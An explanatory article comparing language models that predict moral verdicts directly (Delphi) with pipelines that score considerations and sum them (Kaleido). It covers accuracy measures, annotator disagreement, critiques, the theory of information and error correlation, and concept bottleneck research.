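# Scoring considerations versus predicting moral verdicts directly in language models

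## Two ways for a language model to reach a moral verdict

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Given a short description of an act, it can also produce a moral verdict, such as wrong, acceptable or good. Researchers have built systems that do this since the early 2020s, partly to study how people judge and partly to steer other AI systems away from acts that people condemn. Some systems predict the verdict directly from the description. Others first list the considerations for and against the act (the values, rights, duties, harms and benefits at stake), then score each one and derive the verdict from the scores. Researchers don't yet know which design matches human judgments more closely, and it is harder still to determine what causes any difference.

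Lying to protect a friend's feelings is a good test case because two ordinary norms conflict and people do ask about it. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) grouped about 30,000 situations that members of the public had typed into an online demo of moral judgment. Lies of this sort formed one of the ten largest groups, with 62 entries.

### Straight to the verdict

That demo ran Delphi, the best-known direct predictor, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI and described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A user types in the lie, and Delphi returns a class label with a short phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", writing nothing before the label. The label is positive, negative or discretionary, the class for acts that people regard as up to the individual.

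Its makers started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They trained it first on questions of everyday common sense and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments derived from crowdworkers' answers. For each example, training adjusts the parameters to make the crowdworkers' answer more probable given the description. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) write the quantity to minimize as −Σ log p(j | s), where s is a situation and j is the human judgment on it. This expression has no separate terms for honesty or kindness. If the network weighs the two against each other, it does so within its parameters, where users cannot read the weights.

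*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later account of the system by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, uses almost the same lie to explain why the designers chose examples over rules. "It is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" both apply, and there is no agreed procedure for deciding which takes priority. They reasoned that the network could learn how people resolve such conflicts from a large enough set of human verdicts, without anyone having to state the resolution.

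### List, score, add up

Kaleido takes the opposite approach and makes the conflict between values explicit. Sorensen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Delphi, built it mainly to lay out the plural values behind a decision, rather than to give verdicts. A small extension uses those values to produce a verdict in three steps.

The system first lists considerations. Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for the act, removes irrelevant ones and near-duplicates, and keeps about eight on average. For the lie, the list would include honesty and the friend's well-being.

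Each consideration then gets two scores. The relevance score, R(v|a), measures how much consideration v bears on act a. Kaleido derives it from the probability that the network outputs "relevant" rather than "irrelevant" when given the pair. Honesty is relevant to the lie, but economic well-being is not. The valence, V(v|a), indicates whether the consideration supports the act, opposes it or could do either. Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it.

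An aggregation rule, which is any fixed procedure for turning scored considerations into a verdict, finishes the job. Kaleido's rule is a weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The sum includes every consideration on the list. Suppose valence ranges from −1 (strongly opposes) to +1 (strongly supports), and the system has listed three considerations with the scores below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

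| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.95 | −0.8 | −0.76 |
| The friend's well-being | 0.90 | +0.7 | +0.63 |
| Trust | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | −0.43 |

The total is below zero, so the verdict is "wrong". (A single signed number simplifies Kaleido a little, since the network produces separate probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either".)

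A user who thinks honesty is beside the point can set its weight in the table to zero, which raises the total to +0.33 and flips the verdict to "acceptable". Sorensen and colleagues count this kind of steering among the advantages of the design. But the total also depends on how the list divides up the considerations. Adding "truthfulness" alongside "honesty" with the same scores would lower the total to −1.19 without adding any new information about the lie. That is one reason to remove near-duplicates before summing the scores.

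### Bound verdicts and free verdicts

Kaleido's verdict is bound, meaning that the scores determine it and the network has no further influence after producing them. Anyone with the table and the formula can recompute the answer. The rule need not be a sum. Delphi-Hybrid, a later extension of Delphi, also produces a bound verdict, by searching for a large set of partial judgments that fit together logically and taking a majority vote among them.

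In many experiments described as decomposition, the researcher instead prompts a general-purpose model to write out the considerations and then give its answer. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a model writes reasoning text before it answers. The written considerations don't determine the verdict, so the model may write that honesty and trust both weigh against the lie and then answer "acceptable". This is true even when the prompt asks for numerical scores and a total, as long as the model writes the final verdict itself.

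A language model can agree with people on a moral label and still give different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and seven language models label the same 500 moral questions. For three of the five types of question, they also asked for reasons from a fixed list. In one item, a driver is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues treat the models' reasons only as stated reasons, which may or may not have produced the labels.

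If a bound pipeline matches people's judgments poorly, the fault must lie in the list of considerations, the scores or the rule, and an investigator can check each of them. A good match from a free prompt is harder to explain. The considerations may have improved the match, the extra text may have helped in some other way, or the model's answer may already have been fixed before it generated any text. Although a bound pipeline's formula can be inspected, its scores still come from a neural network as opaque as Delphi's.

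### What accuracy measures

Nearly every comparison of the two designs uses the same measure, the share of cases in which the system's verdict matches the human label (the verdict annotators gave). This share depends heavily on how many labels there are to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues scored Delphi's class labels once with all three classes and once with positive and discretionary merged, because they considered the border between "good" and "up to you" blurry. If annotators called a lie discretionary and Delphi called it positive, the answer would be wrong with three classes but correct with two. Delphi matched the human label 80.4% of the time with three classes and 93.5% with two.

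Such figures are easier to interpret alongside the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a system that ignores the description and always gives the most common label. On the Norm Bank, this baseline is 40.6% with three classes and 66.1% with two. Delphi's accuracy is higher with two classes than with three, but its lead over the baseline is smaller, at 27 points compared with 40. GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 52.3% on two classes when it had seen no examples of the task, which is slightly better than a coin toss but well below the baseline.

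Delphi's most quoted figure, 92.8%, is the average of two rates, 91.2% and 94.3%, at which crowdworkers accepted its free-text answers as plausible. Accepting an answer someone else has written is an easier standard than arriving at the same label independently, so this figure is not comparable to another system's class accuracy.

Annotators also disagree with each other, which makes their labels a less precise standard for comparing systems. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three people judged each item, and any two of them agreed on the label 88.1% of the time. The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the models have reached the human ceiling. With three annotators and two possible labels, 88.1% agreement between pairs implies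 that all three agreed on about 82% of items. A single annotator would then match the majority, which includes that annotator's own vote, about 94% of the time. On nearly a fifth of the items, the "correct" answer was decided by a two-to-one vote, and a gap of a point or two between systems could come entirely from those items.

There are two common ways of handling disagreement among annotators. One is to report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed cases, as Jiang and colleagues did when they collected five judgments per query to test Delphi-Hybrid on hard queries from the public demo. The other is to predict how likely people are to give each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores a model on how well it predicts the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give the positive label. For a lie that splits people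 60 to 40, this probability is more informative than the majority label. However, most comparisons between scored and direct verdicts use majority labels, so the available results mainly measure accuracy against the majority.

### Agreement is not correctness

A system that matched the annotators every time would predict what a particular group of people say, but those people could be wrong about the lie. The Norm Bank's annotators were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

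The sharpest dispute over this point concerns Delphi. A first critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared within weeks of the original Delphi preprint, and Talat and colleagues published the developed version the following year. They argue that a model which outputs moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend, because calling an act wrong is a claim about how the world ought to be. Training on pooled judgments then treats the average view as the correct one. They point out that averaging works for guessing an ox's weight because someone can check the answer, whereas morality can't be measured this way and "is not a test to be passed". Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe. A model that learned it from annotators would score well despite being wrong. They add that moral views change through debate and dissent,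 and that a machine which only issues verdicts gives people nothing to argue with.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes the moral common sense of the people who supplied the data and does not tell anyone how to act. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in many people's judgments of many cases. They grant that deriving prescriptions from such patterns would take further argument, which they do not offer. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments, and they write that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions.

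The reply is a good defense of Delphi as a way to measure people's moral views. Talat and colleagues themselves allow that a model trained on representative data could be useful for describing a population's views, provided it is held to the same standards as surveys and other established methods. The reply is less convincing when applied to Delphi as a product. Users see the answer "it's wrong" with no mention of whose opinion that is, and Delphi's makers have used it to push story-writing software toward more virtuous plots, which is a normative use.

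Accuracy can show only which of the two designs better predicts annotators' verdicts. Predicting annotators can even conflict with judging well. A pipeline that gave heavy weight to equal treatment would score lower against prejudiced labels in the cases where it judged better. A scored list of considerations also gives people something to contest, which answers part of the objection, but accuracy doesn't measure this benefit.

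### Four differences that can pass for an effect of decomposition

A scoring pipeline and a direct predictor can be compared by running both on the same cases and counting how often each matches the labels. But existing systems differ in much more than whether they write down considerations, and any of four other differences can produce a gap that could be mistaken for an effect of decomposition.

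- Training on the labels. A supervised model, one trained on labeled examples of the task it is tested on, learns the annotators' habits along with their morals. A zero-shot system has seen none of those examples. The effect is large even within one model: GPT-3's two-class accuracy on the Norm Bank rose from 52.3% to 68.9% when the prompt included thirty labeled examples.

- The mapping from scores to labels. A total of −0.43 means "wrong" if the cutoff is zero. With three classes and cutoffs at −0.5 and +0.5, the same total means "discretionary". Label calibration, which fits the cutoffs to a dataset's labels and leaves the scores alone, can therefore raise accuracy without any change in how the system weighs honesty against kindness.

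- Model size. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, and the standard version of Kaleido has 3 billion. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi from the smaller T5-large instead of T5-11B, two-class accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%, a modest loss but as big as some of the gaps that studies report between methods.

- Computation per case. Delphi produces one short answer. Kaleido generates 100 candidates, scores each for relevance and then scores the survivors for valence, all for a single lie. A direct predictor allowed the same amount of work could answer many times over and take a vote, so a fair test of the intermediate structure needs a compute-matched comparison, in which both methods may spend the same computation on each case.

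## What theory says splitting a judgment can gain and lose

In a fair comparison, the direct predictor and the scoring pipeline would have the same training labels, calibration, model size and computation. Part of the result would follow from mathematics alone. The pipeline computes its scores from the description of the act, so the scores can't contain information that the description lacks. A perfect direct predictor therefore can't lose to a scoring pipeline. Real predictors are far from perfect, so decomposition could help, and simple arithmetic indicates when it should.

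### The information limit

Call the description X, the scores S and the human label Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If a procedure computes S from X alone, with or without random choices along the way, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The same limit holds for accuracy, because the scoring step followed by any rule that turns scores into verdicts is itself a rule that turns descriptions into verdicts. So the best rule for descriptions is at least as accurate as the best rule for scores.

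A pipeline that bases its verdict only on scores can match the best direct predictor only if the scores keep every distinction that matters to the verdict. If a lie about a haircut and a lie about a medical test get identical scores, the pipeline must give them the same verdict, even if annotators excuse one and condemn the other. A network's knowledge from outside the description, such as how most people feel about white lies, doesn't remove this limit, because that knowledge is part of the scoring procedure and a perfect direct predictor would have it too.

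The limit has little bearing on predictors that people can actually build. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. The ciphertext contains everything the plain text does, yet a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, the ones available to a particular agent. A predictor's surprise is −log of the probability it gives to the true label, and H(Y|X) under V is the lowest average surprise that any member of V can reach when given X. Usable information is how much lower this is than the lowest average surprise V can reach without X. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only ordinary language-processing functions, decrypting the message first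 raises the usable information from about zero to a useful amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature can make existing information easier to use even though it creates no new information.

Scoring honesty and kindness first could make a verdict easier to predict from a description of an act, much as decryption makes a message easier to read, provided direct prediction is hard for the network. Direct prediction could be hard because the network has seen few labeled acts. With a hundred examples, a direct predictor must learn what honesty is, when it is at stake and how much it counts, all from single-word verdicts. A pipeline that can already score honesty only has to learn how much weight to give each score. Direct prediction could also require more computation than the network performs before it answers, a possibility studied in both theory and experiments. Or the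 case could be unlike the training examples. A direct predictor may have learned that acts described with the word "friend" tend to get lenient labels, a shortcut that fails when the description is of a friend who commits fraud.

### Averaging scores

Every score has some error, and combining scores helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. How much they cancel depends on how closely the errors move together. Take k scores whose errors each have variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), with correlation ρ between the errors of any two. The variance of their sum contains k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

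σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ten scores, the variance falls to 0.1σ² if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.55σ² if ρ = 0.5. Typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by 68% and 26% respectively. Adding more scores barely helps when ρ = 0.5, because the variance can't fall below ρσ², which is 0.5σ² in this case. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar lower limit on the error rate when more and more language models with correlated errors combine their answers. Kaleido's weighted sum adds scores for different considerations instead of averaging estimates of one quantity, but its errors cancel by the same arithmetic.

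A single model's scores for different considerations are likely to have correlated errors, because the same network processes the same description each time. If it mistakes a sarcastic remark for a lie, its scores for honesty, trust and respect will all have the wrong valence.

Essay grading gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade Brazilian exam essays on five criteria and measured how far each model's five sub-scores moved together beyond what the essays' quality explained. Psychologists call this a halo, a general impression that affects every sub-score. For six cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call produced all five scores and 0.16 when each criterion got its own call. If we treat these figures as error correlations, the formula gives a variance of 0.45σ² for the mean of five scores from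 one call and 0.33σ² for separate calls. Whether a pipeline uses one call or separate calls may therefore matter about as much as the number of scores it collects.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps far less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a median correlation of about 0.906. At that correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Combining thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Scores for honesty and trust are answers to different questions about the lie, so their errors should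 be less correlated than this.

Using several models only partly solves the problem. In the same data, errors from different models still had a correlation of 0.59. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasts of real events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Arithmetic errors are an exception. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that voting over sampled solutions raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 17.9 points, because different attempts went wrong in different places. Misunderstanding what is at stake in a lie is presumably more like making a bad estimate than slipping in arithmetic, since the misunderstanding would recur in every attempt.

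### Chaining steps

Splitting a judgment into steps can also add places for it to fail. Suppose a pipeline must detect that honesty is at stake, determine whether the statement was a lie, and determine whether kindness excuses it. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten such steps would all be right only about 35% of the time.

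The 73% is the chance that all three steps are correct, and verdict accuracy can be higher. With two possible labels, a chain containing an error may still produce the right one by luck. If half of such chains did, accuracy would be 86%. Correlation between errors, which makes averaging less effective, also helps here. If all three steps fail on the same cases, the chain succeeds 90% of the time.

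One failure is enough to break a strict chain of reasoning, but a majority vote or a weighted sum can tolerate some errors. If three separate judgments of the whole act are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right 97% of the time, because it takes two mistakes to produce an incorrect verdict. The tolerance of a weighted sum depends on how far the total is from zero. For example, if eight considerations contribute −0.3 each and two contribute +0.3 each, the total is −1.8 and the verdict is "wrong". Reversing the sign of one of the eight moves the total to −1.2, and reversing two moves it to −0.6, so the verdict stays the same.

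The lie to protect a friend's feelings is a closer case, with an invented total of −0.43. If the model leaves out trust (−0.30), the total is −0.13 and the verdict stays the same. If it mistakenly counts trust in favor of the lie (+0.30), the total is +0.17 and the verdict flips. Adding up scores therefore protects best against single errors when the case is already clear.

Kaleido combines both structures. The scoring stage spreads errors over many items, but the stages form a short chain, so later stages can't repair an omission from the first. If the list leaves out honesty, scoring everything else perfectly still leads to "acceptable".

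### What a sum cannot represent

A sum of scores cannot reproduce some patterns of judgment, even when every score is accurate. Permission, for example, cancels only the objection it was meant for.

| Act | Permission given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Take Ana's bike | Ana agreed to lend her bike | Acceptable |
| Read Ben's diary | Ben agreed to show his diary | Acceptable |
| Take Ana's bike | Ben agreed to show his diary | Wrong |
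| Read Ben's diary | Ana agreed to lend her bike | Wrong |

A fixed sum gives each act and each permission a set number, adds the two numbers in each row, and calls the row acceptable if the total is above some cutoff. The first two rows contain the same four numbers as the last two, so both pairs have the same combined total. But to get every row right, the first pair's total would have to be above twice the cutoff and the second pair's below it. A fixed sum can therefore get at most three of the four rows right.

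A cutoff does let a sum handle simpler cases. If Ana's bike were the only thing at issue, a large enough positive weight on her permission would cancel the objection. A very large weight can also imitate an override, in which one consideration decides the verdict regardless of the rest, as long as the lesser considerations can't add up to more. Kaleido's rule doesn't allow such large weights, because relevance is between 0 and 1 and valence is between −1 and +1, so a single consideration contributes at most 1 in either direction. Two benefits scored at +0.6 each would outweigh a right to life scored at −1.

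However, Kaleido scores valence separately for each situation, which removes part of the limit. The network takes "taking Ana's bike after she agreed to lend it" as a single input, so it can give property rights a relevance near zero or even a positive valence. If only Ben has agreed, it can give property rights a strongly negative valence. The final step still adds the scores, but they now vary with the situation, so all four rows can be correct.

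However, the network now has to work out how theft and permission interact while it produces a single score, and nobody can inspect that reasoning. It also scores each consideration without access to the other scores, so when honesty and kindness conflict, the pipeline compares them explicitly only by adding their scores. In the extreme case, a network could score honesty at −1 whenever it predicts that the act is wrong overall. The sum would then match human labels exactly as well as that overall prediction does, and the table of considerations would only restate a direct prediction.

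Experiments on the aggregation step can measure how often people's verdicts depart from a sum of the considerations' scores. Psychologists found decades ago that sums do surprisingly well in other kinds of judgment.

### Equal weights against human judges

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared expert judgment with weighted sums of the same information. A "proper" linear model uses weights fitted to give the best prediction, while an "improper" one sets them some other way. The simplest improper model puts every variable on a common scale, gives each the correct sign and weights them all equally. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

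| What was predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from personality tests | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
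| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row, and in three of the four rows with a comparison they also beat fitted weights. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. The doctors had the relevant information but did not combine it well, and a decomposed pipeline is supposed to prevent that failure.

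Fitted weights did worse on small samples because they picked up chance patterns in the data. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights outperform equal ones. For a fixed list of eight considerations, that would mean roughly 120 to 160 labeled acts. The exact weights also matter little as long as their signs are right. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y weight the two variables quite differently, but have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. Imprecise weights are therefore less of a worry for ranking many cases than for judging a case near the border, such as the lie, where changing one weight flips the verdict.

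The method also requires what Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, which means that a higher value on each variable must predict a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. The ellipse experiment meets this condition even though its variables interact. The experimenters set each ellipse's value at ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and grayness. An equal-weight sum reached a correlation of 0.97 because raising one dimension never lowered the value. Moral considerations can violate the condition. For example, careful planning makes a rescue more admirable but a fraud worse, so no fixed sign for planning fits both cases.

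Two differences limit how far these results apply to moral prediction. First, in most of the studies, linear models and human judges both predicted outcomes in the world, such as grades. Here human judgments are the target, so a sum that is more consistent than people are might match their labels less well for that reason. Dawes does report that linear models predict experts' judgments successfully when the condition holds, which is closer to the present task. Second, the sum is compared here with a trained network such as Delphi, and there is no particular reason to think that the network shares people's weakness at combining information.

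### Concept bottleneck models

Work on image recognition is a closer parallel, because the direct predictor there is a neural network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a list of concepts chosen by people and then predict the label from those concepts alone. They compared these with standard networks that predict the label directly from the image. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing color.

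Decomposition slightly reduced error on x-rays, where the two better ways of training the bottleneck model gave an error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.441 for direct prediction. It increased error on birds, where the bottleneck models misidentified 19.9% to 24.3% of images, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the direct model.

Even the advantage may not come from the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues also trained a network without one, which used the same additional annotations to predict the concepts as a side task but was free to predict the label directly. Its error was 0.425 on x-rays, which achieves about two-thirds of the improvement, and 16.2% on birds, the best result of all. Much of the benefit of naming concepts could therefore come from the extra supervision during training, and comparisons of moral pipelines also have to rule out this explanation.

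The bottleneck helped more when data were scarce or conditions changed. On x-rays, one version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the direct model. To test changed conditions, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The direct model's error rose to 63%, while the bottleneck models' error stayed between 48% and 50%. The same wing color appears in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of wing color. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts might not make the models as robust.

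They also worked out when a bottleneck should need less data, for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the label depends on the input only through the concepts. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error (the part that more data could remove), divided by the direct model's, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise in the concepts and the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.91 and the advantage nearly vanishes. Scoring considerations should therefore help when people agree more about whether a consideration such as honesty is at stake than about the verdict.

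Later work showed that a good result from a bottleneck can be misleading. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognize two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. No image showed a four or a five, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score of 0.03 rather than 0.01 for "four" reflects the shape of the digit, and the second network used such differences. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the score for a concept carries information about the label that the concept itself doesn't.

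The bird results appear to depend heavily on it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of birds, compared with the 70% or more commonly reported for bottleneck models. The annotations are noisy, so this isn't a strict upper limit. But when they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models trained on one attribute list per species scored body, wing and tail attributes mostly from the head, which identifies the species well. The moral counterpart would be an honesty score that tracks how bad the whole act sounds.

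Leakage may sometimes be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that practical concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that prevents leakage must lose accuracy. If "scales" is missing from the list, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognize reptiles. This is a reasonable defense if the only goal is to match labels. But leakage makes it hard to tell whether weighing considerations caused the match, because leaked information improves the verdict without any such weighing. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage does not directly hurt performance, so accuracy won't reveal it. One suggested test is to keep only the concepts known to be irrelevant and measure how much accuracy remains.

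### Predictions

If these arguments carry over to moral verdicts, decomposition should help in the following conditions.

- Labeled examples are few. The advantage should shrink, and may reverse, as a direct predictor gets more training labels from the same source as the test.
- Test cases differ from the training cases in wording or subject while the same considerations still apply.
- Several considerations bear on the act and their scores have fairly independent errors. Separate calls should then beat one call that scores everything, and each further consideration should add less than the one before.
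- People find the considerations easier to agree on than the verdict.

It should hurt in others.

- A direct predictor has plentiful labels from the same annotators who supply the test labels.
- One consideration cancels, overrides or reverses another, as with permission. Pipelines that use fixed valences should do worse here than those that rescore valence for each act.
- The list omits something that matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics for language models, warns that models tend to ignore whatever a rubric leaves out, and that longer rubrics create more interference between criteria.
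- The pipeline needs a long run of steps that must all be right, with no vote or sum to absorb a mistake.

If a gain comes from splitting the judgment into considerations, it should persist against a direct predictor trained on the same annotations and given the same computation per case. It should also disappear when irrelevant considerations replace the relevant ones.

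## Kaleido and Delphi scored on the same human labels

Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on four sets of human moral labels and reported Delphi's accuracy for comparison. Delphi was more accurate on all four, by 8 to 15 points after a correction for how Kaleido's scores map to the labels. But Delphi's training data included labels from those four sources and Kaleido's did not, so the gap reflects more than the difference between direct prediction and decomposition.

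### How Delphi learned

Jiang and colleagues started Delphi's training from Unicorn, a version of T5-11B already trained on six collections of commonsense questions. They reasoned that moral judgment often depends on ordinary facts. For example, a system has to know that live sockets are dangerous to judge whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch one with a coin. Skipping the commonsense training lowered two-class accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.3% and left three-class accuracy at 80.4%.

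The second stage was the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets.

| Source | Judgments | What the annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday actions and the social norms around them |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions in short, structured stories |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts that may be offensive or lewd |
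| ETHICS (commonsense part) | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear answer |

The total of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate human judgments, because Jiang and colleagues used templates to reword the data. In one example, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The action appears alone, then with the detail that he has just failed a test, then with his intention to release his frustration, and each version also appears as a question. About 478,000 of the entries are statements to agree or disagree with, and many of those reverse the judgment in an original statement ("it is kind" becomes "it is rude"). The rewording adds no new opinions, but it trains the network to answer consistently when the phrasing changes.

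Delphi needed surprisingly little of this data. In their later account, Jiang and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the examples (fewer than 2,000 judgments), compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. The kind of example also mattered. Training on a mix of simple acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while training on a set seven times as large that contained only simple acts gave 87.1%.

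### Delphi's record against general-purpose models

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% was well above that of the general-purpose models of its day. GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% without examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with thirty. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The published GPT-3 figures also mix two measures. The 82.8%, like Delphi's 92.8%, is the rate at which crowdworkers accepted free-text answers. The 60.2% is the average of GPT-3's two class accuracies, 52.3% on descriptions of acts and 68.1% on statements to agree or disagree with. Measured by average class accuracy, GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 75.6% with thirty, while Delphi scored 95.8%. Examples therefore improved GPT-3's score by about 15 points, rather than the 23 points between the two published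 figures.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by hand to test whether Delphi could adjust to context. They started with a simple act and kept adding or changing details. Both Delphi and GPT-3 disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, for instance, but only Delphi recognized that it's fine "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi judged 88.7% of the situations correctly, while GPT-3 got 75.4% right with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. GPT-3 tended to stick to its default verdict as the context grew more complex. The later account reports Delphi's 16-point lead over the thirty-example prompt, but its lead over the three-example prompt is 13 points.

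According to that later account, whenever the researchers added context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift matched too. In the test cases, one fact cancels or reverses another, which a fixed sum of scores can't represent. Delphi handled most of them without naming any considerations, although its developers also wrote the test.

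*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pilot test of six newer models, including GPT-5 and o3-mini, on some of the same datasets. Every model scored 100% on Moral Stories. On yes-or-no commonsense questions from ETHICS, accuracy ranged from 67% to 84% and averaged 78.5%. Average accuracy on Social Chemistry was only 30.9%, but that task had five classes based on categories of moral concern, so guessing would give 20% and the result isn't comparable with Delphi's on its three-class task. The models in the pilot wrote out their reasoning before answering, so they didn't predict verdicts directly as Delphi does.

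The perfect score on Moral Stories also needs careful interpretation. Each story includes a moral action and an immoral one, written to contrast. A model that sees both only has to pick the worse one, whereas Delphi judged each action separately.

### How Kaleido learned to score

Kaleido's knowledge of considerations comes from GPT-4. Sorensen and colleagues filtered 1.3 million queries from the Delphi demo down to 31,000 situations. For each, they asked GPT-4 to list the relevant values, rights and duties, explain each in a sentence or so, and say whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, and cost just over $1,000 to generate. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the entries and approved the great majority of those.

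They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, on this data. It learned four tasks: proposing a consideration, judging its relevance, judging its valence and explaining it. Training took 19 hours on two graphics processors and used no human verdicts on any act.

Kaleido's scores are the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. For "do a pushup" and the value of health, Sorensen and colleagues' published code gives 0.9975 for "relevant" and 0.0025 for "not relevant". Valence is scored the same way with three answers, and in this example "supports" gets more than 0.999.

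In Kaleido's training data, considerations that GPT-4 had listed for a situation counted as relevant, and considerations from its lists for other situations counted as irrelevant. The relevance score is therefore closer to the chance that GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration than to how much weight people give it. Sorensen and colleagues point this out, and they find only a modest correlation between the score and people's ratings of relevance.

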